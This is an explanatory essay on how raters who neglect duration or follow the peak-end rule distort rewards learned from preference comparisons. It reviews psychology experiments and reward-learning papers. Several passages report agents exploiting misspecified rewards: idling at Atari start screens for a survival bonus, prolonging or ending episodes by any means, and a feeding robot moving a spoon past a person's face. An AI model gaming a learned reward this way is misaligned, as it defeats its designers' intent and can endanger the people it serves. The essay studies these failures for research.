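Other comparisons can lower the reward again. Adding a moment at level 4 to a series that consists only of a 2 makes both the peak and the end worse, raising the peak-end score from 2 to 4. The rater then chooses the shorter series 88% of the time, and that pair alone would give $r_4 = -2$. If both comparisons are equally common, the best fit for $r_4$ is 0. The rater likes adding a moment at level 4 after something worse but dislikes it after something milder, and a reward that depends only on the current moment can't represent both preferences.

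### When length goes together with quality

The learned reward for a step can also have the wrong sign when raters judge only the outcome. Suppose every step looks the same to the learning program, so it has only one reward $r$ to learn, and people choose a success over a failure 90% of the time. To match these choices, the program must make the success's total reward exceed the failure's by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

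In one task, a failed run lasts 10 steps and a successful one lasts 20. The ten extra steps have to account for the whole preference for success, so $r = 0.22$. In another task, the lengths are reversed, so $r = -0.22$. The raters in both tasks cared only about success, but the first agent learns to prolong the episode by any means, and the second learns to end it by any means, including failure.

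Letting the program assign a separate bonus $g$ to reaching the goal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the task where successes end early, the total is $10r + g$ for a success and $20r$ for a failure, so any values with $g - 10r = 2.2$ fit equally well. One solution is a bonus of 2.2 with no step penalty, but slight L2 regularisation, which discourages large values by penalising their squares, selects $r \approx -0.22$ and $g \approx 0.02$. A step penalty can fit the choices with smaller numbers than a bonus because it counts ten times in each comparison, while the bonus counts once. Comparing two successes of different lengths would remove the ambiguity, because raters who care only about success would be indifferent and the program would have to set the step penalty to zero.

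Atari games provide a clear example. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) learned rewards from 12 example runs per game. The true game scores determined which run in each pair was better, so human attitudes to time played no part. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, the researchers then used the learned reward to evaluate four partly trained players and one that did nothing. The table shows the least trained, the most trained and the idle player. The last column is the predicted total divided by the number of steps.

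| Player | True score | Steps | Predicted total | Predicted per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least trained | 339 | 1,078 | 24.3 | 0.023 |
| Most trained | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 0.025 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 0.025 |

The learned reward for these players is little more than a step count. Among the trained players, that count tracks skill well because better players last longer, but it ranks the idle player far above all of them. Adding one ranked example of 3,000 idle steps corrected the order. The idle player's predicted total fell to −321.7, while the trained players' totals stayed slightly above zero.

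The same paper tested the effect of length more directly in Space Invaders, using games that a person recorded in several deliberate styles. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored no points but lasted 938 steps, and its predicted total was 83.0. Shooting only the aliens in two columns scored 315 points in 728 steps, but its predicted total was 56.2. When the researchers counted only the first 600 steps of each game, the predicted total fell to 32.4 for hiding and 34.6 for shooting two columns, and the three highest-scoring styles had the three highest predicted totals. In the racing game Enduro, the idle player's run lasted about as long as most of the others, and the learned reward correctly ranked it last without any correction.

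*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), which uses a related method, reports that the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and that agents sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it instead of starting the game. The researchers fixed this by adding four 500-step examples of doing nothing and ranking them last. The comparisons may not have been the only cause, because the researchers also passed the learned reward through a function whose output is always positive, so every step received some reward.

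To check how much of their success came from rewarding survival, they trained other agents on a reward of 1 for every step. In Q\*bert, these agents averaged about 17,000 points, against 770 for the demonstrator. In Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game by doing nothing, they scored 0 and 1. A reward for lasting longer can therefore seem to reflect a good understanding of one game and still be useless in another.

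*DERAIL* found a similar pattern in three implementations of the same imitation-learning algorithm. Two matched the expert when every step was worth 1 but did worse than acting at random when every step was worth −1. The third succeeded when every step was worth −1 and failed when every step was worth 1.

High accuracy on new comparisons doesn't rule out such errors. Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each. The reward functions predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons correctly, but robots trained on them succeeded in only 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for robots trained on the true rewards. In a feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front. The program learned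 to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind the head. Length played no part in these failures, but it can cause the same kind of failure if it correlates with quality in the examples but no longer does when the agent looks for new ways to earn reward.

### When raters add up and the learner averages

The opposite mismatch, in which the rater chooses by total reward and the program fits mean reward, has different effects. In the worked example, the rater would now choose the longer of two quality-1 segments 88% of the time and the longer of two quality-2 segments 98% of the time. The program predicts 50% for both pairs whatever rewards it assigns, so it can't learn that more of these steps is better.

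The averaging program learns that quality 2 is better than quality 1, by about 1.7 per step, but this depends on the lengths being balanced. If every comparison is between six steps of quality 1 and two steps of quality 2, the totals are 6 and 4, and the rater chooses the mediocre segment 88% of the time. The program then learns that a step of quality 1 is worth 2 more than a step of quality 2. An agent trained on this reward will choose the worse behaviour even in a task of fixed length, where an error in the offset alone would have done no harm.

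Whether a rater adds or averages can reverse its preference about length. Dumoulin and colleagues used a language model trained on long sentences as a simulated rater. The rater scored sentences using the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word). These logarithms are never above zero, so each extra token can only lower their sum. The rater preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 tokens 97% of the time when it compared sums, but only 5% of the time when it compared averages per token. The researchers consider averaging more realistic, since a person shouldn't favour a short sentence merely because there are fewer possible short sentences.

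Confusing summing with regret also does more harm in one direction than in the other. Knox and colleagues simulated choices in 100 grid worlds using one preference model, then learned from them using the other. A program that assumed summing but learned from regret-based choices did better than one that assumed regret but learned from choices based on totals. Both did worse than programs whose model matched the rater's.

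### When the bias disappears

The bias disappears if the two segments in each pair have the same length, even if lengths differ from pair to pair. In the worked example, keeping only the two equal-length pairs gives a gap of about 0.31 between the qualities, and the comparisons no longer push the zero point up or down.

But segments of equal length leave the offset undetermined, and an arbitrary offset can do just as much damage. When Knox and colleagues removed the pairs containing early endings from their human data, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7 and the policy learned with regret scored 0.999, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 1 is optimal. Padding a short segment with imaginary steps restores the information about the offset, but if raters ignore length, it also restores the bias, because the segments still have different numbers of real steps.

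Comparing segments of equal length also doesn't correct for the peak-end rule. The series 8-5-2 and 2-5-8 have the same length and total, but their peak-end scores are 5 and 8.

Using excerpts of equal length also does not prevent the learner from treating length as a sign of quality when the labels come from longer runs. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) ranked whole Atari games, then trained on equal-length excerpts from each pair, labelling the excerpt from the better game as better. That excerpt never started earlier than the other, which encouraged rewards that rise as a game goes on. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss.

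The bias is harmless if the agent always takes the same number of steps at deployment, even if raters compared segments of unequal length. With the rewards from the worked example, an agent that takes 100 steps of quality 2 earns 15 and one that takes 100 steps of quality 1 earns −15, so the rewards rank them correctly. But if someone later uses the same rewards in a task the agent can end early, the agent will again stop rather than take a step of quality 1.

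## Experiments in which people ignore duration

The errors derived above occur only if raters give little weight to length. Psychologists have gathered evidence on this since the early 1990s, though they asked people about pain, noise and unpleasant films, not robots. Some of their experiments resemble a rater's task much more closely than others.

### Judging someone else's experience

A rater who compares clips judges from the outside, using a record of what happened. Participants in a 1992 experiment by Varey and Kahneman were in a similar position. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) summarises the experiment. Participants saw a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, which another person had supposedly given every five minutes while, for example, standing in an uncomfortable position or listening to loud drilling.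 The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes, and participants judged how bad each was overall.

A formula that combined only the worst and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variance in these judgments. Adding duration to the formula accounted for a further 3%, a small but statistically significant effect, so participants did not ignore duration completely. The 94% figure comes from a later reanalysis of the published data, which makes it weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

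Two of the series were 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4. As shown above, a summing program can learn from this pair to seek out mild discomfort. Participants judged the longer series to be much less bad, which violates temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a bad moment makes an episode worse and adding a good one makes it better.

Fredrickson and Kahneman use the example of a course of painful daily injections to argue that suffering adds up. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted this. Partial return adds up reward in the same way. Temporal monotonicity is a weaker condition, because a score in which each extra minute counted for less than the one before would still satisfy it. The preference for 2-5-8-4 violates temporal monotonicity, so it rules out that kind of score as well as a plain sum.

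Varey and Kahneman told participants that recovery was immediate, so participants who believed this had no further discomfort to estimate after either series. Without this information, a last rating of 8 might have suggested that more pain was coming, and a person who judges by bootstrapped return would have counted that against the shorter series.

The task was still easier than a rater's in one respect, because participants received a number for every moment, while a rater watching a robot has to work out how well it is doing.

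*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports similar judgments about whole lives. In three studies, participants neglected duration when they rated how good a life had been. They rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it continued for some moderately bad years, an effect the researchers name after the Soviet dissident Alexander Solzhenitsyn.

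The same studies also tested whether the position of the added years mattered. Adding them in the middle of the life had a weaker effect than adding them at the end. A plain average over the years would be the same in both cases, so the ending seems to carry extra weight. The materials may have encouraged this, because participants read brief life narratives, in which a decade can take up one sentence. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, which describes these materials, argues that events after a person's death can shift such ratings much as an ending does, although no sum over the moments of the life could include them.

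### Films of different lengths

Fredrickson and Kahneman then studied people's own feelings, using twelve film clips that had no plot and hardly changed in content from beginning to end. Six were pleasant, such as a puppy playing with a flower, and six were disturbing, such as an amputation. They made a short version of each clip from roughly its first third. Thirty-two students each watched six clips in the long version and six in the short one, moving a slider to show how they felt from second to second. After each clip, they marked their overall pleasure or displeasure on a 100-millimetre line.

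Of the experiments in this section, this one is most like the case of the two walking clips, because it varies length while keeping the content roughly constant. The table gives the averages. Feelings are on a scale from −7 to 7, and a higher overall rating means more pleasure for the pleasant clips and more displeasure for the disturbing ones.

| | Pleasant, short | Pleasant, long | Disturbing, short | Disturbing, long |
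|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in seconds | 36.5 | 110.5 | 28.8 | 84.2 |
| Most intense feeling | 3.05 | 3.74 | −3.33 | −4.60 |
| Feeling at the end | 2.61 | 2.30 | −2.96 | −4.00 |
| Overall rating | 49.7 | 52.9 | 55.2 | 65.3 |

For the pleasant clips, tripling the length made no reliable difference to the overall rating. For the disturbing clips it added 10 points, which was too much to put down to chance. But the students also felt worse as these clips went on. When Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the most intense and the final feeling, the average correlation between length and overall rating was −.02 for the disturbing clips and .06 for the pleasant ones. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.)

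Twenty other people watched the long versions. In 83% of their answers about the disturbing clips, they said the content had not changed, but in 72% they said their own feelings had worsened. Longer clips made the later moments feel worse, and overall judgments followed those feelings, with no sign that viewers also took into account how long the feelings had lasted.

Fredrickson and Kahneman are cautious about the near-zero correlations. Each one rests on only six clips per person. A longer clip also has more chances to produce an extreme moment, so controlling for the peak may remove part of the effect of length. They put more weight on the finding that, for the disturbing clips, length had a correlation of .41 with the peak feeling and .32 with the final feeling, but only .26 with the overall rating. If people added up their feelings over time, length should correlate more strongly with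 the overall rating than with the peak or final feeling, because a long clip contains worse moments and also more of them.

Ratings of one pleasant clip, of waves breaking on a beach, clearly violated temporal monotonicity. Viewers rated the long version lower overall than the short one, 45 against 51, although their average feeling stayed positive until the end. That feeling had become less positive by then, which would lower either an average or a peak-end score.

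Similarly, a rater watching clips of agents may find a robot's flailing more irritating the longer it lasts, and so object more to a longer clip without giving any weight to length itself. A program that adds up rewards would treat this as evidence that each extra second of flailing lowers the total reward by the same amount.

In a second experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman had 96 students watch the same clips and rank them as advice for making one pleasant and one unpleasant videotape for future viewers. For the unpleasant tape, they asked the students to rank the clips so as to minimize overall unpleasantness. Length seems relevant here, since longer clips would add more unpleasantness to the tape. Yet length affected the rankings no more than it had affected the ratings. Ariely and Loewenstein later objected that the students may have expected the researchers to settle the lengths themselves.

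Half of the students knew about the ranking before they watched, and the other half learned about it afterwards. For the disturbing clips, the correlation between length and ranking was .24 in the first group and .12 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. For the pleasant clips, the correlations were .06 and .11. People who compare clips of agents resemble the first group, because they know in advance what they must decide, and they answer within seconds. If the difference is real, experiments that rely on memory overstate how much these raters neglect length.

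### Patients and the people treating them

Redelmeier and Kahneman extended the research to medical pain in a study published in 1996. They asked patients undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible instrument, to rate their discomfort every minute. Fredrickson and Kahneman report early results from 101 patients, whose procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes. The patients judged the whole experience immediately afterwards and again a month later. Discomfort at the worst moment and during the last few minutes predicted both judgments well, but the length of the procedure did not significantly predict either.

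The attending doctor and nurse also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that these judgments too followed the worst and final moments and were unrelated to duration. The doctor and nurse had a task much like a rater's, since they watched someone else's whole episode and then judged it. Unlike Varey and Kahneman's participants, they had to infer the discomfort from what they saw.

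In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000), Ariely and Loewenstein point out a weakness in the study: only 17% of the patients had received no drugs, and the sedatives used in such procedures distort the sense of time. Kahneman answers in the same article that the patients' worst pain still averaged 7.7 out of 10, that the few patients without anaesthesia showed no effect of duration either, and that the doctors were not sedated. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that the doctors may have taken the drugs' effects on their patients into account.

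A month after the procedure, the researchers also asked 89 patients whether they would choose a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in future. The correlation between this choice and the length of their colonoscopy was .01. This is weak evidence of duration neglect, because the answers were not very sensitive to anything about the procedure. Even peak and end pain together explained less than 4% of their variance.

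Also, nobody had lengthened a procedure on purpose, and long colonoscopies may differ from short ones in other ways. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman addressed this problem in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for a short time at the end. Armitage (2025) explains in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* that the tip stayed still then, so these patients had a longer procedure with a milder ending.

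Patients who had the longer procedure rated the final moments as less painful than the other patients did, 1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale. They also rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, 4.4 against 4.9, though this difference is small. About half of all the patients came back for another colonoscopy, and *Memories of colonoscopy* reports that the odds of returning were 41% higher in the group with the longer procedure. Because patients were randomly assigned, differences between them can't easily explain this. Armitage adds that the patients didn't know why their procedure had been extended, and that telling them might weaken or remove the effect.

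### The cold-water experiment

None of the patients in the trial experienced both versions, so none could choose between them. Ten years earlier, Kahneman and colleagues had run a cold-water experiment that allowed such a choice. In one trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C. Most students found these last 30 seconds less painful, but still painful. Some had the long trial first and others the short one. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

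Twenty-two of the 32 participants chose the long trial. If they had been trying to minimize their pain, none would have chosen it, because it contained all the pain of the short trial plus more.

The students had reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14 throughout each trial. After 60 seconds, it averaged 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. Over the last 30 seconds of the long trial, it fell by an average of 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who reported little or no relief.

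For those 11 students, the long trial added roughly another half-minute of the same experience, much like the extended bad stretch in the table of predictions above. Their nearly even split fits averaging or the peak-end rule better than adding up. But with only 11 people, this split is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 77%, so the study could have missed a considerable preference for the shorter trial.

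After choosing, the students compared the two trials in several respects. Their choices correlated .80 with their judgments of which trial had caused more discomfort overall, but only .16 with their judgments of which had lasted longer. One student, just after comparing the durations, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Many also wrongly believed that the short trial had been colder at its worst moment.

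Reporting discomfort from second to second might have made the worst and last moments stand out. Kahneman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without the live reports, and 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial. Across the two experiments, 46 of 69 participants, or two thirds, chose it.

### A failure of attention

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the neglect to attention rather than to ignorance or a policy of disregarding duration. When people evaluate an episode, they think of a few striking moments and how those felt. Fredrickson and Kahneman point out that people readily measure childbirth, hospital stays and prison sentences by their length, so they evidently think duration matters. Kahneman and colleagues also doubt that the students who chose the long trial would have kept a hand in the water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds.

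The cold-water results support only part of this account. Of the 32 students, 17 correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference, and six thought it had been shorter. For the other 15, not knowing that the long trial was longer explains the choice as well as ignoring duration does. The film experiment is better evidence because viewers could hardly have missed the difference in length. On average, they estimated the long clips to be twice as long as the short ones, which is less than the true ratio, but they still gave duration little weight.

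If inattention is the cause, drawing attention to time should restore its influence, as Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest. The layout of a labelling program could then affect raters' answers. When two clips play side by side and one stops before the other, the difference in length is hard to overlook. A rater who watches them one after the other, with no clock on the screen, is more like the students with their hands in the water.

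### What the choice of the longer trial proves

In the joint comment, Kahneman agrees with Ariely and Loewenstein that choices like those of the cold-water students do not by themselves demonstrate duration neglect, because a person can take duration into account and still prefer the longer trial if the better ending matters more to them than the extra duration.

Suppose a student scores each trial by averaging the worst and the last discomfort and then adding 0.04 for every second. In the short trial, the worst and last discomfort are both 8.4 and the 60 seconds add 2.4, so the score is 10.8. In the long trial, the last discomfort is about 5.7, so the average is 7.05, and the 90 seconds add 3.6, which gives 10.65. The long trial scores slightly lower, so the student prefers it, even though duration makes up about a third of its score.

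The same applies to the series 2-5-8-4. Both results are evidence that people don't add up the moments, because adding a bad moment can't make the total smaller. To show that people neglect duration, an experimenter has to change the length of an episode and leave its moments as they were, or check whether judgments follow duration across many episodes. The films, the colonoscopies and the .16 correlation provide this second kind of evidence, which is less dramatic than the choice of more pain over less. The distinction matters for reward learning because a rater who gives duration even a modest weight can keep a learned reward from having the wrong sign, as in the worked example above.

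### Recent experiments and the pooled evidence

Later researchers have looked for the same patterns in milder experiences. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018), people worked on a demanding mental task and afterwards rated the total effort and total discomfort it had involved. The average, peak and end of their ratings during the task each helped predict these judgments, but the sum of those ratings did not, even though people had been asked for totals.

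Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, had 32 students learn either four or eight English words with a phone app. The short task took 61 seconds on average and the long one 115. The groups rated the experience almost equally, at 7.0 and 6.7 on a nine-point scale where higher means more pleasant. Xie and Li do not consider this a strong test of duration neglect, because the long task was also twice as much work. With 16 people in each group, the result is also compatible with a large effect of length.

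The students rated a recording, as people do when they label agent behaviour. Right after the task, they watched a recording of their own screen and rated it page by page. The average of the peak and end ratings correlated at .76 with the overall judgment, while the mean over all pages correlated at only .31.

Length may also matter indirectly. *Affective integration in climate change communication* (2026) lists replications of the peak and end effects with emotional pictures, smells and memory tasks, and cites evidence that both effects become stronger as a sequence gets longer. If this holds for clips of agents, a fall in the last second would lower a robot's rating more after a minute of walking than after five seconds. If people averaged over the whole clip, the fall would lower the rating less after a minute, because it would be a smaller share of the clip.

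The broadest evidence comes from *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The correlation between the peak-end score and people's overall judgments was .581 (95% confidence interval .487 to .661). The effect of duration was "essentially nil". The peak-end effect was stronger than the effects of the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend and the amount of variation, and it held up under all the conditions the team examined.

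A correlation of .581 accounts for about a third of the variance in people's judgments. This is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but far below the 94% in Varey and Kahneman's experiment, where people based their judgments on little more than a short list of numbers. Raters who watch real behaviour will probably also be less predictable than the people in that experiment.

Alaybek and colleagues also found that the overall average predicted judgments about as well as the peak and end did. The pooled data therefore don't favor either an averaging model or the peak-end rule, partly because the average and the peak-end score tend to rise and fall together. In the film experiment, the peak and final feelings for the disturbing clips had a correlation of .91, and Fredrickson and Kahneman found that the mean feeling added nothing.

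Studies that separate the scores have conflicting results. Xie and Li's small study favours the peak and end, and so does the stronger effect of years added at the end of a life. But in a study of three national samples, reviewed in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026), the best predictor of how people rated a whole day was their average feeling, with each part of the day weighted by its length. People largely ignored how the day had ended. The same paper suggests that the peak-end rule works best for intense experiences, and it cites a study in which the rule became less predictive some weeks after the event.

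The weighted average of a day corresponds to the mean reward per step. It depends on how long each part lasts, but not on how long the whole lasts. Clips of agents could be used to distinguish this rule from the peak-end rule. One clip could show a robot that walks well for nine seconds and then falls over, and another could show a robot that walks equally well for nineteen seconds before the same fall. Someone who averages would prefer the second clip, because the fall makes up a smaller part of it, while someone who follows the peak-end rule would rate the two clips alike, as long as the fall is the most intense moment in both.

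## Experiments in which people take duration into account

People who judged series such as 2-5-8 had nothing to remember, and each saw episodes of several lengths. They could easily have added up the numbers, yet duration barely affected their judgments. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, suspected that the list format caused this. Most people find it easier to estimate the average of a list than its total, but on a bar graph they can judge the total from the shaded area.

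### Numbers and graphs

Liersch and McKenzie had 113 students rate 36 episodes from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (extremely bad). The 24 main episodes lasted 15, 25 or 35 minutes. Each longer episode had the same average, worst and final discomfort as a shorter one, as 2-3-4-5-6-7-8 does with 2-5-8. Some students saw the episodes as lists of numbers, while others saw bar graphs that always had room for 50 minutes, so a short episode left most of the graph blank.

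Length made no reliable difference to the ratings when students saw lists, but every increase in length made the ratings reliably worse when they saw graphs. The blank space in the graphs might have drawn attention to length, so a third group saw lists with ten slots, some of them empty. Duration affected this group's ratings about as little as it affected those of the students with ordinary lists.

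In a second experiment, 120 other students all saw graphs, but for two of the three groups the time axis ended when the episode did. The shaded share of such a graph reflects the average discomfort, not the total, and in these groups the effect of duration shrank by about half. This happened even when longer episodes had visibly wider graphs, so seeing the difference in length was not enough to make people take it fully into account.

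Liersch and McKenzie also worked out which rule best explained each student's ratings:

| Display | Adding | Averaging | Peak-end | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List with ten slots | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Graph with 50-minute axis, first experiment | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |
| Graph with 50-minute axis, second experiment | 33% | 28% | 38% | 3% |
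| Graph cut off at the end of the episode | 13% | 44% | 33% | 10% |
| Cut-off graph stretched to a fixed width | 18% | 38% | 38% | 5% |

Even the most favourable display led only about a third of the students to add up the discomfort. The 35-minute episodes contained 2.3 times as much discomfort as the 15-minute ones, but the published averages imply that ratings with the 50-minute axis rose only from about 39 to about 50 in the second experiment. These students took duration into account, but gave it far less weight than it has in partial return.

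The first row of the table also weakens the original case for the peak-end rule. The list group's average ratings closely matched those of Varey and Kahneman (correlation .89). They correlated almost equally well with the episodes' means (.87) and peak-end scores (.84), even though students who averaged outnumbered those who followed the peak and end by three to one. When Liersch and McKenzie removed the students who followed the peak and end, the correlation with the mean rose to .95 and that with the peak-end score fell to .63. Pooled judgments can therefore seem to follow a rule that only a minority of people use, and the same could happen with a reward model fitted to the pooled choices of many raters.

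### Pain that rises and falls

Duration can also affect people's judgments of their own pain. In Ariely (1998), *Combining Experiences Over Time*, 20 people held a heated probe against the forearm for 10 or 14 seconds and then rated the overall pain. Ariely converted the ratings to a scale with a standard deviation of 10. At a steady 45 °C, the extra four seconds raised the ratings by 5.8 points, perhaps because some people did not feel that heat as pain until after ten seconds. The extra time made no reliable difference at a steady 46, 47 or 48 °C. When the temperature rose or fell during the trial, stretching the same pattern from 10 to 14 seconds raised the ratings by 1.3 points.

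Ariely then tested a wider range of durations by squeezing 40 people's fingers in a vise for 10, 20 or 40 seconds. Going from 10 to 40 seconds raised the ratings by 2.7 points, while the strongest steady pressure was rated about 22 points higher than the weakest. Duration had a larger effect when the pressure changed (5.5 points) than when it was steady (2.4 points). The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful, because 5.5 and 2.4 imply an average of about 4.2 points over all the patterns, not 2.7, but the direction of the difference agrees with the first experiment.

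In a statistical model of these ratings, the strongest predictor was how fast the pain was rising or falling in the second half of a trial. Peak pain and final pain also predicted the ratings, as did duration, though less strongly. People can therefore give extra weight to the peak and the end without neglecting duration.

Ariely's tentative explanation is that people adapt to a steady pain, so it feels weaker as it goes on, which offsets the extra time. He doubted that adaptation works quickly enough to explain the results of trials this short. It is even less clear that adaptation would affect someone watching a robot, though a viewer might well stop paying attention to a robot that walks the same way throughout.

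During half of the vise trials, people also reported their pain from moment to moment by moving a cursor. In those trials, duration had less effect on their overall ratings. Ariely suggests that people drew on these running reports, which pulled the overall rating towards the average. Fredrickson and Kahneman's film viewers also gave running reports, so doing this may have increased their neglect of duration.

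Interruptions have a related effect. Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, played annoying sounds to 54 students, either continuously or with five-second silences between the parts. Continuous sounds that grew louder towards the end scored 30 points worse, out of 100, than those that grew quieter. The silences cut this gap to 15 points. Someone who keeps pausing a clip, or who scores it in parts, may likewise give less weight to the ending, though this would move their judgment towards an average rather than a sum.

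### What people think the question means

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?*, investigated two reasons why people who care about duration might not show it in their ratings. One is conversational norms, the unspoken rules people use to work out what a speaker wants to know. Someone who asks how painful a dental appointment was probably wants to hear about the pain, not the length, so a person who leaves duration out may simply be answering the question. The other is the standard of comparison. If a person rates a long noise against other long noises, the rating doesn't reflect its length.

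Across four parallel studies, Ariely and Loewenstein independently varied how much the response method relied on conversational norms and on a standard of comparison. Participants gave more weight to duration when the method relied less on either. In one study, they considered one sequence of pain at a time and said how much money they would want for undergoing it, and duration clearly affected their answers. This makes sense, because naming a price for more pain requires thinking about how long it will last.

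In the joint comment that the three researchers published alongside the article, Kahneman objects that all four studies were within-subject, meaning that every participant experienced several durations. He argues that this design draws attention to duration and suggests that the experimenter expects it to matter, so an effect was practically guaranteed. Schreiber and Kahneman had already found an effect of duration with a within-subject design in *Determinants of the remembered utility of aversive sounds* (2000). Some of their listeners still chose more unpleasantness over less, as most students had in the cold-water experiment of Kahneman and colleagues.

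Ariely and Loewenstein reply that all four studies used the same general procedure, so the design can't explain why duration had more influence in some than in others. They also varied the starting level, slope, average and final intensity of the sequences so that duration would not stand out. They note that other within-subject experiments, including Schreiber and Kahneman's, produced much weaker effects than theirs.

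The reply is partly convincing, because the way people answer does seem to change how much weight they give duration. But Kahneman's objection still applies to the amount of weight, because an experiment that exposes everyone to several durations can't show how much duration counts when nothing draws attention to it.

### Where Kahneman and his critics agreed and disagreed

The three researchers agree that people usually remember an episode as something like a snapshot that leaves out its duration. They also agree that people use duration, at least to some extent, when it is obvious or something draws attention to it, as when someone chooses between five days of a cruise in first class and two weeks in tourist class.

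Kahneman disagrees with Ariely and Loewenstein about whether anyone has shown complete neglect of duration in choices. He argues that if neglect came only from ambiguous rating questions, it would disappear when people choose. It didn't disappear in the film rankings or in the colonoscopy patients' stated preferences, but Ariely and Loewenstein don't regard the rankings as real choices and consider the colonoscopy result too weak to support a conclusion.

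Ariely and Loewenstein think an experimenter could make people neglect duration in their choices, but could do the same with other attributes. Suppose people see many unpleasant pictures, each with a small payment for viewing it, and later choose between pictures from memory. They predict that people would choose mostly by the pictures themselves and show "money neglect". On this view, the experiments show that people overlook any inconspicuous attribute.

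A later study suggests that people can neglect duration even in decisions about the future. Shin, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *The Hedonics of Debt*, asked people whether they would accept various loans. Making a loan 40% longer at the same monthly payment, which raises the total repayment by 40%, did not significantly reduce their willingness to accept it. People concentrated on the monthly or average payment instead. Like the mean reward per step, the monthly payment is an easily available number that leaves out duration.

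Researchers also disagree about whether it is a mistake to remember episodes without their duration. Ariely and Loewenstein think it is usually sensible. Suppose someone remembers a job as paying 120 dollars and has to decide whether to do it again for six hours. They have to recall that the earlier job took four hours, work out that it paid 30 dollars an hour, and then multiply by six. Someone who remembers the hourly rate only has to multiply. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that neglect leads to bad decisions only when people don't know how long the next episode will last, can't control its length, and could have predicted its length from that of the last one, a combination they consider rare.

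Kahneman replies that people don't reliably take duration into account. Their feelings about the snapshot guide their next choice unless something calls attention to duration, which is how they end up choosing the longer cold-water trial.

Reward learning can go wrong in a similar way. Ariely and Loewenstein's defence works only if someone accounts for duration before making a decision. A program that treats a judgment of average quality as a judgment of total value never does this. It would need to learn the value of a typical step from the judgment and the value of continuing from another source, such as a separate question to the rater.

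The researchers also disagree about which experiments resemble ordinary life. Kahneman argues that people normally judge events one at a time. He compares duration to the number of animals killed in an ecological disaster. People who hear about a single disaster tend to ignore the number, but the number affects their judgments when they see several disasters with different death tolls. Ariely and Loewenstein answer that people constantly trade time against other things, for example when they choose a route home or decide whether to cook, and that they have plenty of experience with how long each option takes.

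A person who labels many pairs of clips of different lengths is in effect taking part in a within-subject experiment, so we don't need to settle here which side is right about ordinary life.

Kahneman claims that such designs always produce a statistically significant effect, but a significant effect can be small, as Varey and Kahneman's results show.

### Familiarity

Familiarity with a kind of event may make people sensitive to its duration, as an explicit comparison does. *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) proposes that people ignore the duration of an isolated event because they have nothing to compare it with. For example, few people know whether 40 seconds is long for an unpleasant noise. People should be able to judge the duration of a familiar event without a second event for comparison, just as most commuters know whether 40 minutes is long for their journey.

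Most raters are unfamiliar with clips of a simulated robot at first, but after a few hundred they will know how long a typical one lasts. If the proposal is right, clip length should affect their judgments more at the end of a labelling session than at the beginning, and a program that fits one preference model to all the labels would not capture this change.

### Predictions for raters who compare clips

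None of these experiments tested people comparing clips of an agent's behaviour, so applying them to labelling is a prediction. Several features of the task should make duration count for more than it did with the films or the colonoscopies. Raters usually judge many pairs, and the lengths may vary from pair to pair. They also compare two clips directly, which Ariely and Loewenstein consider the most important influence on whether people notice a difference. Finally, raters answer within seconds, so they depend less on memory.

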